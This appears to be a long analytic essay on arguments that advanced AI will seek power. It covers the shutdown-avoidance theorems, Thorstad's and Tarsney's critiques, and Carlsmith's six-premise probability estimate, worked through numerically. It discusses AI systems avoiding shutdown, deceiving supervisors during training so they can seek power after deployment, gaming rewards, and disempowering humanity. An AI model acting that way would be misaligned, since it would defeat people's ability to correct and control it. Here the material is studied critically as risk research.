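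Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent that can choose whether to shut down in a situation it never met in training. Rewards for states the agent never visited did not affect its training, so rearranging them produces a goal that still fits its past behaviour. In this model the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but it can return to certain other states repeatedly. If it is patient enough to benefit from returning to n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training lead it to avoid shutdown. The proportion is at least half with one such state and at least 90% with nine.

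To get this result, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent cannot reach any state it visited in training, so its training places no limits on the rewards that matter to its choice. They also assume that the agent's goal is drawn at random, with equal probability, from all the goals that fit its training. CoinRun gives some reason to doubt this second assumption. When the coin moved, the agent continued a simple pattern from training rather than doing something arbitrary. If systems usually generalise this way, their response to a shutdown command will depend heavily on how they learned to respond to similar commands. Krakovna and Kramar list both among the assumptions they want future work to relax or test.

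### From the theorems to a forecast

A system may avoid shutdown without trying to take power from people. The robot in the example avoids the dock by walking into the kitchen, which harms nobody. Thorstad calls this problem premise shifting. Shutdown avoidance helps explain why people could not easily stop a system that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that a system would try. He adds that power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is just a good position from which to achieve one's goals. A system that wanted to save the whales would also want to be in a good position to do so. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a formal account of whether, when or why agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others.

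Gallow's work on instrumental divergence makes this gap harder to close. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that if we assume little about a system's designers, the only convergent aims are keeping options open, keeping one's present goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow argues that disempowering humanity might even remove options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. And a system that prefers to keep its options open may not prefer it strongly enough to cause a catastrophe.

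Thorstad next objects to how the theorems count states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. The agent might count sheep there, for example. Suppose the robot's dock becomes a Dreamland with five states, while the kitchen and hall stay the same. Seven different rewards can now be arranged in 5,040 ways, and in 3,600 of them the highest reward is in Dreamland. By the same reasoning as before, most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland and staying there.

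If this prediction is correct, engineers can easily solve the problem by offering AI systems a Dreamland. If it is wrong, that is probably because a sophisticated system would treat one sheep-counting state much like another. But then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the original argument about shutdown has the same weakness. A defender could propose counting only the differences likely to matter to a system's goals, and the outside world may well contain many more of these than any Dreamland. This reply is reasonable, but it requires information about the system's goals, which the theorems were supposed not to need.

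Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its actual values, not on permutations of them. He imagines choosing whether to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In 18 of the 24 permutations of these values, the best option is a crime. The permutations would matter only if his genes and upbringing could easily have given him those values instead. They don't show that he is lucky not to be a criminal, or that adding more crimes to the list would make him more dangerous.

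This objection seems decisive against equating "most reward functions" with "most AI systems", but it doesn't show that training will produce good values as reliably as a normal upbringing does. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect training to learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. He may be right, but his example of the old lady doesn't show how often training will produce the right motivation along with that knowledge.

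### The best replies

The strongest defence of the theorems treats the count as a way to represent ignorance about an agent's goals. Christian Tarsney takes this approach in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, where he models a randomly generated goal with a probability distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no goal in advance. If most goals would lead an agent to seek power, and developers cannot easily check an agent's goals before deploying it, they should not be extremely confident that they have removed the tendency. This is much weaker than predicting that AI systems will seek power, but it could still justify concern, because even a small chance of an existential catastrophe matters a great deal.

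This reply avoids the objection about permutations because it makes no claim about which values an agent could easily have had. The Dreamland problem remains, since treating all outcomes alike still depends on what counts as a single outcome. Developers are also far from completely ignorant, since they choose how to train their systems. Thorstad argues that theorems that leave out those choices show at most that designers should use some judgment. Tarsney himself is unsure how hard it will be to give AI systems the right goals, and he aims to defend only part of the case for catastrophic risk.

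His own formal results are more general than the earlier theorems in that they allow an agent to have any utility function over final outcomes, not just a sum of rewards over time. He still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, though he doubts the argument that every sufficiently optimised agent must do so. He concludes that power is a convergent goal in some sense, but also proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. For example, whether money or secret information would give an agent more power may depend on what the agent wants. Knowing that power is a convergent goal then doesn't help to predict which one it will choose.

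Tarsney argues that the theory is more informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. In the extreme case, if one option would let an agent bring about any outcome, no alternative can be better for it, whatever its goal. This holds only if the agent doesn't care how it gained its power, because an agent that values never having seized control can't get what it wants by seizing it.

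*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers another reply, which does not depend on counting goals. It argues that training itself would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. A system with ambitious misaligned goals would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would therefore earn high rewards, and training would strengthen the goals that led it to behave well. After deployment, it could seek power more openly. Unlike Turner's theorems, this argument gives a reason why training might favour dangerous goals. But it assumes a system that already has such goals and understands when its supervisors would penalise it. Whether training produces such systems is an empirical question.

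## How does Carlsmith's six-premise argument work?

A forecast of AI catastrophe has to consider whether training produces systems that seek power, whether companies will be able to build such systems, whether they will want to, and whether people could contain the damage. Carlsmith turns these questions into six premises and gives a credence for each. If all six are true, there will be an existential catastrophe by 2070.

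### The systems and the failure he has in mind

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It doesn't have to be good at everything, and it can consist of many smaller programs working together. It plans if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It is strategically aware if that model represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. For instance, it could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

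Most familiar machines lack at least one of these properties. A thermostat doesn't plan. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans, but its model of the world covers only the board. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't by itself make a language model a planner, because the model may not be choosing its words to achieve anything.

This definition requires much less than Omohundro's argument did. An APS system only has to resemble a human planner enough that we can predict what it will do from its objectives and its model of the world. It does not have to maximise expected utility, modify itself or have simple goals.

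Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if the designers did not intend it and it results from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that steals from the company is misaligned, but one that loses money because it misjudged a share price is not, since its objective was the one its designers intended. He distinguishes two standards for power-seeking (PS). A system is fully PS-aligned if it would not seek power in misaligned ways on any physically possible input, and practically PS-aligned if it does not do so on any input it will actually receive.

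Suppose an AI system that manages a company's accounts would start buying itself computers if anyone gave it the password to the company's bank account. If nobody ever does, the system is practically but not fully PS-aligned. Developers can therefore achieve practical PS-alignment by giving a system better objectives, by limiting its abilities or by controlling the situations it encounters. The last two methods leave the bad objectives in place, so they work only if the developers correctly predict what the system can do and which situations it will encounter.

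### The six premises and the reasons for them

These are the premises, slightly paraphrased, with the credences from 2021. Each credence after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

1. By 2070, it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Practically PS-aligned systems will be much harder to develop than systems that would seek power in misaligned ways once deployed, but that look attractive enough for someone to deploy them (40%).
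4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in misaligned ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow to the point of permanently disempowering almost all of humanity (40%).
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The 65% for feasibility is Carlsmith's own forecast, and he spends little of the report defending it. It draws on research at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that starts from the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning. He can imagine a somewhat lower number but thinks anything under 10% would be strangely confident.

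Carlsmith's main reason for premise 2 is that planning and strategic awareness are useful. To sell a product, run an experiment or win an election, one has to choose actions for their likely effects in a complicated world, and a system that can't do this will be much less helpful. He leaves a 20% chance that the premise is false, mainly because these tasks might not require an APS system. When he wrote the report, it was unclear whether the best program for the strategy game StarCraft used high-level planning, though one might have expected playing well to require it. He thinks people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities an AI system will need for a task.

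Premise 3 combines a claim about engineering with a claim about temptation. On the engineering side, developers usually train a system on something they can measure, which may differ from what they want. When researchers rewarded an AI for hitting green blocks along a boat race course, it drove in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect measure may not be enough, because a system can do well in training while pursuing some other goal, as the CoinRun agent did. Developers also understand little of how their systems work inside, and a strategically aware system might detect that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. Carlsmith therefore expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult.

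But the premise requires only practical PS-alignment to be difficult, and he is much less sure that it is. Strongly penalising every attempt to seek power that developers observe in training might remove most of the tendency. The premise also requires unsafe systems to be attractive enough that someone would deploy them. Nobody will sell many house-cleaning robots that kill cats, so systems with obvious failures will mostly stay in the laboratory. A system could look safe by deceiving its developers, but it would need goals that extend beyond the test, enough to gain from deployment, and the ability to fool people who are looking for deception.

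People could also be tempted to use an unsafe system that hasn't deceived anyone. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have engineered chimpanzees cleverer than people. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or work out how to win a senate race in return for food and entertainment, but they would seize power if that got them more food. Someone would probably use them during a pandemic even knowing this, and politicians who refused their help would start losing to those who accepted it. His 40% estimate reflects both the strength of this temptation and his doubt that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones.

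The 65% for premise 4 is higher because it already assumes that aligned systems are hard to build and misaligned ones are tempting to deploy. Carlsmith expects developers to vary widely in how careful they are. The less responsible ones would deploy risky systems first, and the others would then feel pressure to keep up. Most of the harm from a disaster would fall on future generations, who have no say, and the world's slow response to climate change makes him pessimistic that governments will coordinate.

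Damage of $1 trillion, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still fall far short of ending human control, which is the main reason Carlsmith gives premise 5 only 40%. A disaster of that size could lead to product recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on certain systems. High-profile accidents similarly led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power. But Carlsmith doubts that people would necessarily fix the underlying problem. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. The premise also doesn't require a single AI system to take over the world. Many systems could disempower humans together, just as humans control the future of chimpanzees without any one person ruling the world.

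Carlsmith admits he hasn't thought much about premise 6. One could reject it by arguing that all sufficiently intelligent minds eventually come to value the right things, so AI systems would create a good future without us, but he finds this argument unconvincing. He thinks humanity might one day be right to share power with AI systems, but the premise concerns a loss of power that people did not choose.

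### Does premise 2 mean an 80% chance that anyone would build agents?

Carlsmith's 80% for premise 2 is the probability that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems, which are agentic planners that also have strategic awareness and abilities beyond those of the best humans in some powerful field. Some readers have taken it as the probability that anyone would try to build AI agents at all. Carlsmith can't have meant that, because he counts AlphaGo as an agentic planner, and it existed years before the report.

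Carlsmith also uses "incentives" more broadly than usual. In his example, people will pay for tables, and the only cheap way to make one is from flammable wood. He would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would prefer a fire-resistant one. Similarly, a company that just wants a good research assistant has an incentive to build an APS system if that is the cheapest way to get one. The premise would also be true if systems became strategic planners as a side effect of becoming more sophisticated.

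A reader who understands the premise correctly could still think 80% is too low. Carlsmith doesn't say how much spending would make incentives count as strong, so if a few billion dollars a year is enough, the premise seems close to certain. The best reason for doubt is that the premise is about the time when APS systems become feasible, and by then some other kind of AI might do the same work more cheaply. This dispute has little effect on the overall estimate. Raising the credence from 80% to 95% and leaving the others alone increases the final probability from 5.1% to 6.1%.

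### Where instrumental convergence comes in

Carlsmith uses instrumental convergence to support premise 3, on the difficulty of making safe systems, and premise 4, on the damage that unsafe ones would do, rather than as a premise of its own. His version is that if an APS system sometimes plans strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives, we should expect, in general and by default, that it is not fully PS-aligned either. In other words, if its objectives are bad enough to cause other misaligned behaviour, it would probably seek power in some situations too.

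He describes this as "not a conceptual claim, but rather an empirical claim", and he gives a possible exception. In his example, an AI system runs an electrical grid for two towns. Its designers want it to supply both, but because of a flaw in its objectives, during certain storms it plans how to send electricity only to town A. The system might hack into other computers to improve its calculations, or resist engineers' attempts to take back control of the grid, but it might also never consider such plans. In that case it would be misaligned, and town B would have no electricity during those storms, but the system would not be seeking power in the relevant sense.

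Training might produce many systems like this, since developers will penalise power-seeking whenever they see it. Carlsmith says this would be great news but suspects it would be hard to achieve. The system is strategically aware, so the model of the world it uses for all its plans shows that more computers or more control would help it supply town A. It would therefore have to search widely for ways to reach its goal while consistently passing over some of the most effective ones, which he compares to "a delicate dance".

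Most of us rarely consider murdering anyone. Carlsmith argues that we lose little by ignoring the option, since murder would hardly ever help us get what we want, partly because we care about not murdering people and partly because of the consequences. He expects that people who regularly benefited from murder, such as sociopaths in a very violent society, would consider it much more often. This suggests that the grid system would be more stable if power-seeking plans scored badly on its own objectives than if it merely failed to consider them. But to build such a system, the designers would have to get at least part of its objectives right, which is the problem they started with.

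A related objection is that most people don't spend their lives pursuing power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but almost anyone would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. This is a fair reply to the claim that people don't want power. It does less to answer Thorstad's point that people have scruples about how they get it, because picking up the cheque wrongs nobody. Carlsmith accepts that ethical constraints are one reason people seek less power than they could.

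For evidence from AI, Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The researchers rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to get past the barricade with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away first. So agents can learn to control resources without being rewarded for it directly. But the researchers were not trying to discourage this behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of how well developers could train it away.

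Even if this version of instrumental convergence is true, it doesn't establish premise 3 or premise 4. It implies that a flawed system would seek power on some physically possible input, but those premises depend on what systems do with the inputs they actually receive. So Carlsmith can be sympathetic to instrumental convergence and still give premise 3 a probability of only 40%. He also suspects that this part of the argument could mislead, because the prediction assumes robust planning, in which a system reliably notices and uses whatever would help it. Calling a system a planner in some looser sense wouldn't justify expecting that behavior.

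### Multiplying the credences

By the chain rule, the probability that all six premises are true is the product of the six credences:

0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52

0.52 × 0.40 = 0.208

0.208 × 0.65 = 0.1352

0.1352 × 0.40 = 0.05408

0.05408 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The result is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. The table below gives the probability that each premise is the first to be false, which shows where he should expect the argument to fail. These probabilities are calculated from his six credences, and he does not list them himself.

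| First premise to be false | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible | 1 − 0.65 | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 0.65 × 0.20 | 13% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 0.52 × 0.60 | 31.2% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 0.208 × 0.35 | 7.3% |
| 5. It disempowers almost all of humanity | 0.1352 × 0.60 | 8.1% |
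| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 0.05408 × 0.05 | 0.3% |
| None, so all six are true | 0.05408 × 0.95 | 5.1% |

Most of the probability of avoiding this kind of catastrophe comes from at least one of the first three premises being false. On these figures, there is a 79% chance that APS systems are not feasible by 2070, that nobody has strong incentives to build them, or that safe ones are not much harder to build than unsafe ones. Premises 3 and 5 both have a credence of 40%, but premise 3 is almost four times as likely to be the first to fail, because premise 5 only matters if the first four are all true, which has a probability of 13.5%. So most of Carlsmith's optimism doesn't depend on people regaining control after a disaster.

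The 5.1% is a lower bound, because a power-seeking catastrophe could happen without fitting all six premises. For instance, a system might escape from its developers before anyone decides to deploy it, or a system that doesn't quite meet the definition of APS might seek power. Carlsmith says he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases. That would still leave out catastrophes in which power-seeking by AI plays no central role, such as one where AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

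### Shorter and more positive versions

Because the way an author divides up a problem may affect the answer, Carlsmith also gives three other versions of the argument in an appendix. The shortest has three premises. He gives a 65% chance that APS systems become feasible. If they do, he gives a 35% chance that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that are attractive to deploy. If both are true, he gives a 20% chance that deployed systems disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, which also rounds to 5%.

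The 35% is lower than the 40% in the longer version because it no longer assumes strong incentives, and without them fewer unsafe systems would be attractive to deploy. Carlsmith gives strong incentives an 80% chance, so these cases contribute 0.80 × 40% = 32%. The other 3 percentage points must come from the 20% of cases without strong incentives, so his credence in premise 3 in those cases must be 3% / 20% = 15%.

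The two versions are slightly inconsistent. If all six premises are true, so are the three shorter ones, which means the short version should give a probability at least as high as the long one. But the short version gives 4.6% and the long one gives 5.1%. Raising the short version's last credence from 20% to 23% would remove the inconsistency. The error hardly matters when most of the credences are rounded to the nearest 5%, but it shows how multiplying can reveal a conflict between judgments that each seem reasonable.

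The other two versions describe ways for things to go well. In the shorter one, Carlsmith gives 35% to APS systems not becoming feasible. If they become feasible, he gives 65% to safe ones not being much harder to build. If safe ones are much harder to build, he gives 80% to humanity avoiding catastrophe. Any one of these is enough, so we should not multiply the three numbers. The total is 0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80), or about 95%. In the longer one, he restates all six premises positively, with credences of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%. The chance that at least one of them is true is again about 95%, the sum of the first six rows of the table.

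The close agreement between the versions is only weak evidence that the wording made no difference. Carlsmith tried to keep his numbers consistent, and he admits that he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Giving each version to a different group of people would be more informative.

### How much the answer can move

Small changes to several credences have a large combined effect. If we lower each of the first five by ten percentage points and leave the last at 95%, the calculation becomes:

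0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.95 ≈ 1.8%

If we raise them by ten points instead, it becomes:

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 12%

The higher answer is more than six times the lower one, although no credence differs by more than 20 points between them. The same change in points affects the product more when the starting credence is lower. Raising premise 3 from 40% to 50% increases the product by a quarter, whereas raising premise 2 from 80% to 90% increases it by only an eighth.

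When Carlsmith tried low and high credences in the premises, he got answers from about 1% to about 40%. Six equal credences would each have to be about 46% to give 1%, and about 86% to give 40%. He also drew the credences at random from plausible ranges, which narrowed the spread of answers. But he points out that this misses some of the ways the premises are related. For instance, a person who is too optimistic about how easily developers can control AI systems could easily be too optimistic about premises 3, 4 and 5 at once.

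Carlsmith says his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, so he asks readers to put very little weight on the numbers. He gives them because a phrase like "significant risk" could mean almost anything, while a reader who disagrees with an estimate of 5% can look for the premise behind the disagreement.

### The 2022 revision and the 2025 chapter

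Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10% in May 2022 but didn't publish new credences for the six premises. Readers therefore can't tell which of his judgments changed, which makes the revised figure harder to examine than the original. It is also misleading to present the 2021 credences as the basis for the revised estimate, since they multiply to about 5%.

Carlsmith published a shorter version of the argument as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025). He had announced it in a post, *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2023), which said it was less than half the length of the original. In the conclusion, he compares developing AI to creating a second advanced species that might be much more powerful than us and that we might not be able to control.

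The structure of the argument stayed the same. Thorstad, a critic of the argument who co-edited the collection, took his list of premises directly from the chapter. His list keeps the 2070 deadline. He notes that each premise in the chapter is conditional on the previous ones, but his list drops the conditions and treats every premise as a separate claim. This helps a critic, who then needs to cast doubt on only one claim to undermine the argument. But Carlsmith's credences don't apply to the premises in that form. He gives a 40% chance that humanity loses power if AI systems have already caused $1 trillion of damage and the other earlier premises are true. His unconditional credence that humanity will lose power is much lower, because he thinks the earlier premises probably won't all be true.

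## What is lost and gained when power-seeking becomes a premise?

Carlsmith's six premises together still entail his conclusion. If AI systems will seek power in unintended ways, if this will permanently disempower almost all of humanity, and if such disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, then there will be an existential catastrophe. Omohundro and Bostrom had earlier concluded from the nature of goals and planning that capable systems would tend to resist shutdown and acquire resources, whereas Carlsmith makes harmful power-seeking a premise and assigns it its own credence.

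Making power-seeking a premise gives up less certainty than it seems to. The older arguments had premises too, and a valid argument makes its conclusion certain only for someone who is already certain of the premises.

### Valid arguments with uncertain premises

The philosopher Ernest Adams worked out how doubts about the premises of a valid argument carry over to its conclusion. If a claim has a probability of 90%, its improbability is the remaining 10%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives one of Adams's main results, which Patrick Suppes first established in 1966. The improbability of the conclusion is at most the sum of the improbabilities of the premises:

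1 − P(conclusion) ≤ [1 − P(premise 1)] + … + [1 − P(premise n)]

In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of being false, and equals that sum only if no two premises are ever false together.

If a valid argument has two premises that are each 90% probable, its conclusion is guaranteed to be at least 80% probable. With ten premises at 95%, the guaranteed minimum is 50%, and with enough such premises it falls to zero. Adams and Levine mention the lottery paradox as an example. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each claim that a particular ticket will lose has a probability of 99.9%, but together the claims entail that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false.

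The bound describes the worst case. Ten premises at 95% have about a 60% chance of all being true if they are independent, and a 95% chance if they are always true or false together. The bound improves when one premise can stand in for another. Suppose a system will seek power if it plans well and either has a goal that power would serve or came to want power for its own sake during training, and someone gives 90% to the planning and 80% to each of the other two claims. Adding the doubts (10%, 20% and 20%) guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 50% likely. But good planning needs just one of the other two claims to be true, so a sharper theorem from Adams and Levine counts each of those doubts at half its size, which raises the guarantee to 70%.

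Omohundro's argument also yields only a probability if we are unsure whether its assumptions hold for real systems. Suppose someone is 90% confident in each of four claims about a future AI: it will plan like an expected utility maximiser, more resources would help it achieve its goal, nothing else it values will count against taking them, and it will have a way to take them that is worth the risk. From the argument, she can then conclude only that the AI is at least 60% likely to take the resources.

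Adams's bound guarantees nothing about the conclusion of Carlsmith's argument, because his doubts about its six premises (35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%) add up to 215%. Carlsmith can still calculate 5.1% because each of his credences is conditional on the earlier premises, whereas Adams's bound holds however the premises are related.

### What the older arguments had to lose

The most obvious loss is generality. Omohundro claimed that his drives would appear in advanced systems of any design, while Carlsmith's premises cover only APS systems. But Omohundro's reasoning supported his claim only for systems that maximise expected utility, or would come to do so, and whose goals leave out most of what people care about. Carlsmith's definition is broader in some ways, since an APS system doesn't have to maximise expected utility or have simple goals.

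Carlsmith's definitions also retain something like a derivation of power-seeking. He says he tried to define planning and strategic awareness to support the prediction that a system will, by default, seek power if it would pursue problematic objectives in some situation, power would help it do so, and its model of the world shows this. For systems that fit the definitions, this prediction is nearly true by definition. The uncertainty is then about whether the systems that companies build will fit them.

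The older arguments also seemed not to depend on how developers train a system. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney proves that this independence has limits. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and must choose between two kinds of power. A veto lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each. A boost lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

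An agent that is happy with every outcome except one will take the veto, because the boost would leave a 1/6 chance of the outcome it hates. An agent that wants only one of the four will take the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. We can't predict the choice without knowing whether the agent's goals are easy or hard to satisfy, and how easy an AI system's goals are to satisfy depends on how it acquired them.

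The older arguments are stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that. Seeking power there is risky and rules out other things a person might want, such as a quiet private life. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting how AI systems would behave in such a world. Carlsmith doesn't assume that one system will dominate the world, so he can't rely on the case of nearly absolute power, where training matters least.

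Under the heading "Nothing from nothing", Thorstad draws partly on Gallow's work to argue more broadly that nobody can show that AI systems will seek power in a harmful way without substantive assumptions about what those systems are like and what they want. If that is right, no argument for harmful power-seeking could have been independent of how the systems are trained, so Carlsmith loses very little by giving up that independence.

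Carlsmith keeps the older arguments' explanation of why a system would seek power, which is that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition", and uses it as a reason for his credences. Dropping it would be a more serious loss, because a credence of 65% doesn't explain why a system would seek power.

Carlsmith also sketches a version that doesn't mention planning or goals. Suppose a system reliably brings about some result in many complicated situations. If we should expect this behaviour to carry over to a new situation, and gaining power there would help bring about the same result, then we should expect the system to gain power. He notes that this expectation is weaker if developers trained the system to bring about the result without any observable power-seeking. This version explains less than Omohundro's did, since it leaves open when a behaviour will carry over,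 but it makes clear which fact about training we would need to know.

The remaining loss is support for the probability beyond one person's judgment. The older arguments didn't have this support either, because they gave no probability. Bostrom's phrase "default outcome" is compatible with a wide range of probabilities. Any mathematician can check a power-seeking theorem, but someone has to judge how well its assumptions fit real systems before using it to estimate a probability for them. Tarsney notes that one could calculate how often a random agent would make a particular choice by assuming, for example, that its utility for each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The hard part is justifying that assumption for an AI system.

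Carlsmith's estimate depends on his own judgment, and he gives two reasons to be wary of that judgment. The people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. The scenario also strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong. Both reasons suggest his estimate could be too high. He tried to allow for them in his credences, but readers can't check whether he allowed enough.

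### What the premises make possible

Critics of the older arguments could also say which step they rejected, as Armstrong did. Credences add a measure of how much each step matters. Suppose two people both put the probability of catastrophe at about 1.3%. The first agrees with Carlsmith except that she lowers premise 3 from 40% to 10%, because she expects safe systems to be nearly as easy to build as tempting unsafe ones. The second lowers premise 5 from 40% to 10% instead, because he expects people to regain control after a disaster.

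Their totals match, but the same news should change their estimates by very different amounts. If research convinced both of them to raise their probability for premise 3 to 80%, his estimate would double to 2.6%, and hers would rise eightfold to about 10%. They also have reason to support different precautions, since she should care most about whether safe training methods work and he about whether governments could shut down dangerous systems in an emergency.

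Two people can compare their probabilities for a premise only if they mean the same thing by it. Carlsmith admits that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market and that two people who seem to disagree about one may be interpreting it differently. Phrases like "much harder to develop" and "superficially attractive to deploy" are easy to interpret in different ways. He thinks the overall probability that humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2070 is less ambiguous, so people may really disagree about that probability even when their apparent disagreement about a premise is partly about wording.

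Credences also make it easier to admit exceptions. When Omohundro found three kinds of system that might not protect their utility functions, he had to restrict his claim to "almost all systems". Carlsmith can accept that some misaligned systems, like his electrical grid controller, would never consider seeking power. His argument stays valid, and he can lower a credence in proportion to how common he expects such systems to be.

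### Do premises 3 and 4 need a derivation?

Premises 3 and 4, on how hard safe systems are to build and how much damage unsafe ones will do, both depend on some reason to think a system with the wrong goals would seek power. Thorstad calls one common informal case for this the argument from misalignment. Its defenders expect people to deploy many misaligned systems, and infer that a wide range of agents would probably seek power to a catastrophic degree. Since small flaws would not have that effect, they need a reason to expect severe ones. They point to cases where developers rewarded the wrong thing, or where a system learned a goal that worked only in training.

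Thorstad replies that rewarding the wrong thing is most dangerous when developers have to reduce a goal to a simple formula, such as maximising the time people spend watching videos. Language models understand ordinary instructions and moral concepts well enough that developers may not need such formulas. He also expects generalisation errors to become rarer and less extreme as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations, as happens with people.

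Carlsmith's report has the best reply to the point about understanding. He expected capable systems to learn what people want whether or not they were aligned, because the knowledge is useful for so many tasks. If he is right, GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone tumours is weak evidence of good goals. Suppose a system with good goals would refuse 99% of the time, and a system that knew the right answer but didn't care about it would refuse 95% of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely should raise her credence in good goals only from 50% to about 51% after a refusal.

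Thorstad denies that any known failure comes close to the severity the argument requires. Whether he is right depends on how one measures severity. The agent that collected keys and ignored the chests pursued the wrong goal entirely in place of the right one, and it did no harm because it had no power to do any. Thorstad's observation that many of these systems were very simple is more convincing, since a simple system has little opportunity to learn that keys matter only because they open chests.

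Carlsmith also needs to show less than the argument from misalignment does, because that argument's conclusion is about a wide range of agents, whereas premise 4 is about only some of them. Suppose 50 companies deploy advanced systems, and each has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster of the size in premise 4. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Real companies use similar methods, so their chances aren't independent, and the true figure could be much lower. But the example shows how premise 4 could be probable even if most advanced systems were harmless.

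So premises 3 and 4 don't need a derivation, but they still need some version of instrumental convergence. Without a link between bad goals and power-seeking, the boat that drove in circles to hit the same green blocks would be evidence only that AI systems will be useless in surprising ways. Carlsmith needs a tendency strong enough that some systems with bad goals would seek power despite being trained not to.

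If Thorstad's criticism succeeds, it defeats the claim that catastrophic power-seeking follows from having goals and planning well. It also gives a reason to lower some of the credences in a probability estimate, but Thorstad doesn't say by how much. A reader who halves premise 3 to 20% and lowers premise 4 to 50% gets an overall probability of about 2%. A reader persuaded that severe misalignment is very unlikely might lower premise 3 to 1%, which gives about 0.1% with the other credences unchanged.

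### Near-certainty without six credences

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, still defend a much stronger conclusion than Carlsmith's. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they consider it an "easy call" that people would lose control of such a system by default, even though much else about the future of AI is hard to predict.

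The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional on someone building a superintelligence, so it would be unfair to compare Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty with Carlsmith's 5%. If we assume that APS systems are feasible and that people have strong incentives to build them, his remaining four credences multiply to about 10%. In the book, a superintelligence is better than people at everything, while an APS system might outperform the best humans only at some powerful tasks, so Carlsmith's estimate for a superintelligence could well be higher.

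The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a largely sympathetic but frustrated review, finds three premises that the book defends at length:

1. A superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to.
2. It would almost surely want something that would destroy humanity as a side effect.
3. All existing plans to prevent this will fail.

The reviewer adds two that the book relies on but barely defends:

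4. Nobody can build a superintelligence in the near term without also giving it the ability to develop and pursue long-term goals.
5. It makes no sense to wait for more warning signs before acting.

To support the first premise, Yudkowsky and Soares point out how easily a modern army would defeat one from the 1800s, and how completely humans dominate other animals. They also tell a story in which an AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, so that people need the AI to find cures. They predict that something much more intelligent than us would find some way to win, but they don't predict this particular attack.

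The second premise resembles instrumental convergence. An AI might kill people without hating them, because it used up the oxygen in the atmosphere, produced too much waste heat, or wanted to make sure that nobody built a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't reliably prevent this, because training a system to behave well is not the same as making it want what people want. The reviewer replies that developers have trained some behaviour very reliably, since a chatbot asked for 2 + 2 will answer 4 every time. She was unsure both before and after reading the book whether developers could shape an AI's wants well enough to keep people safe.

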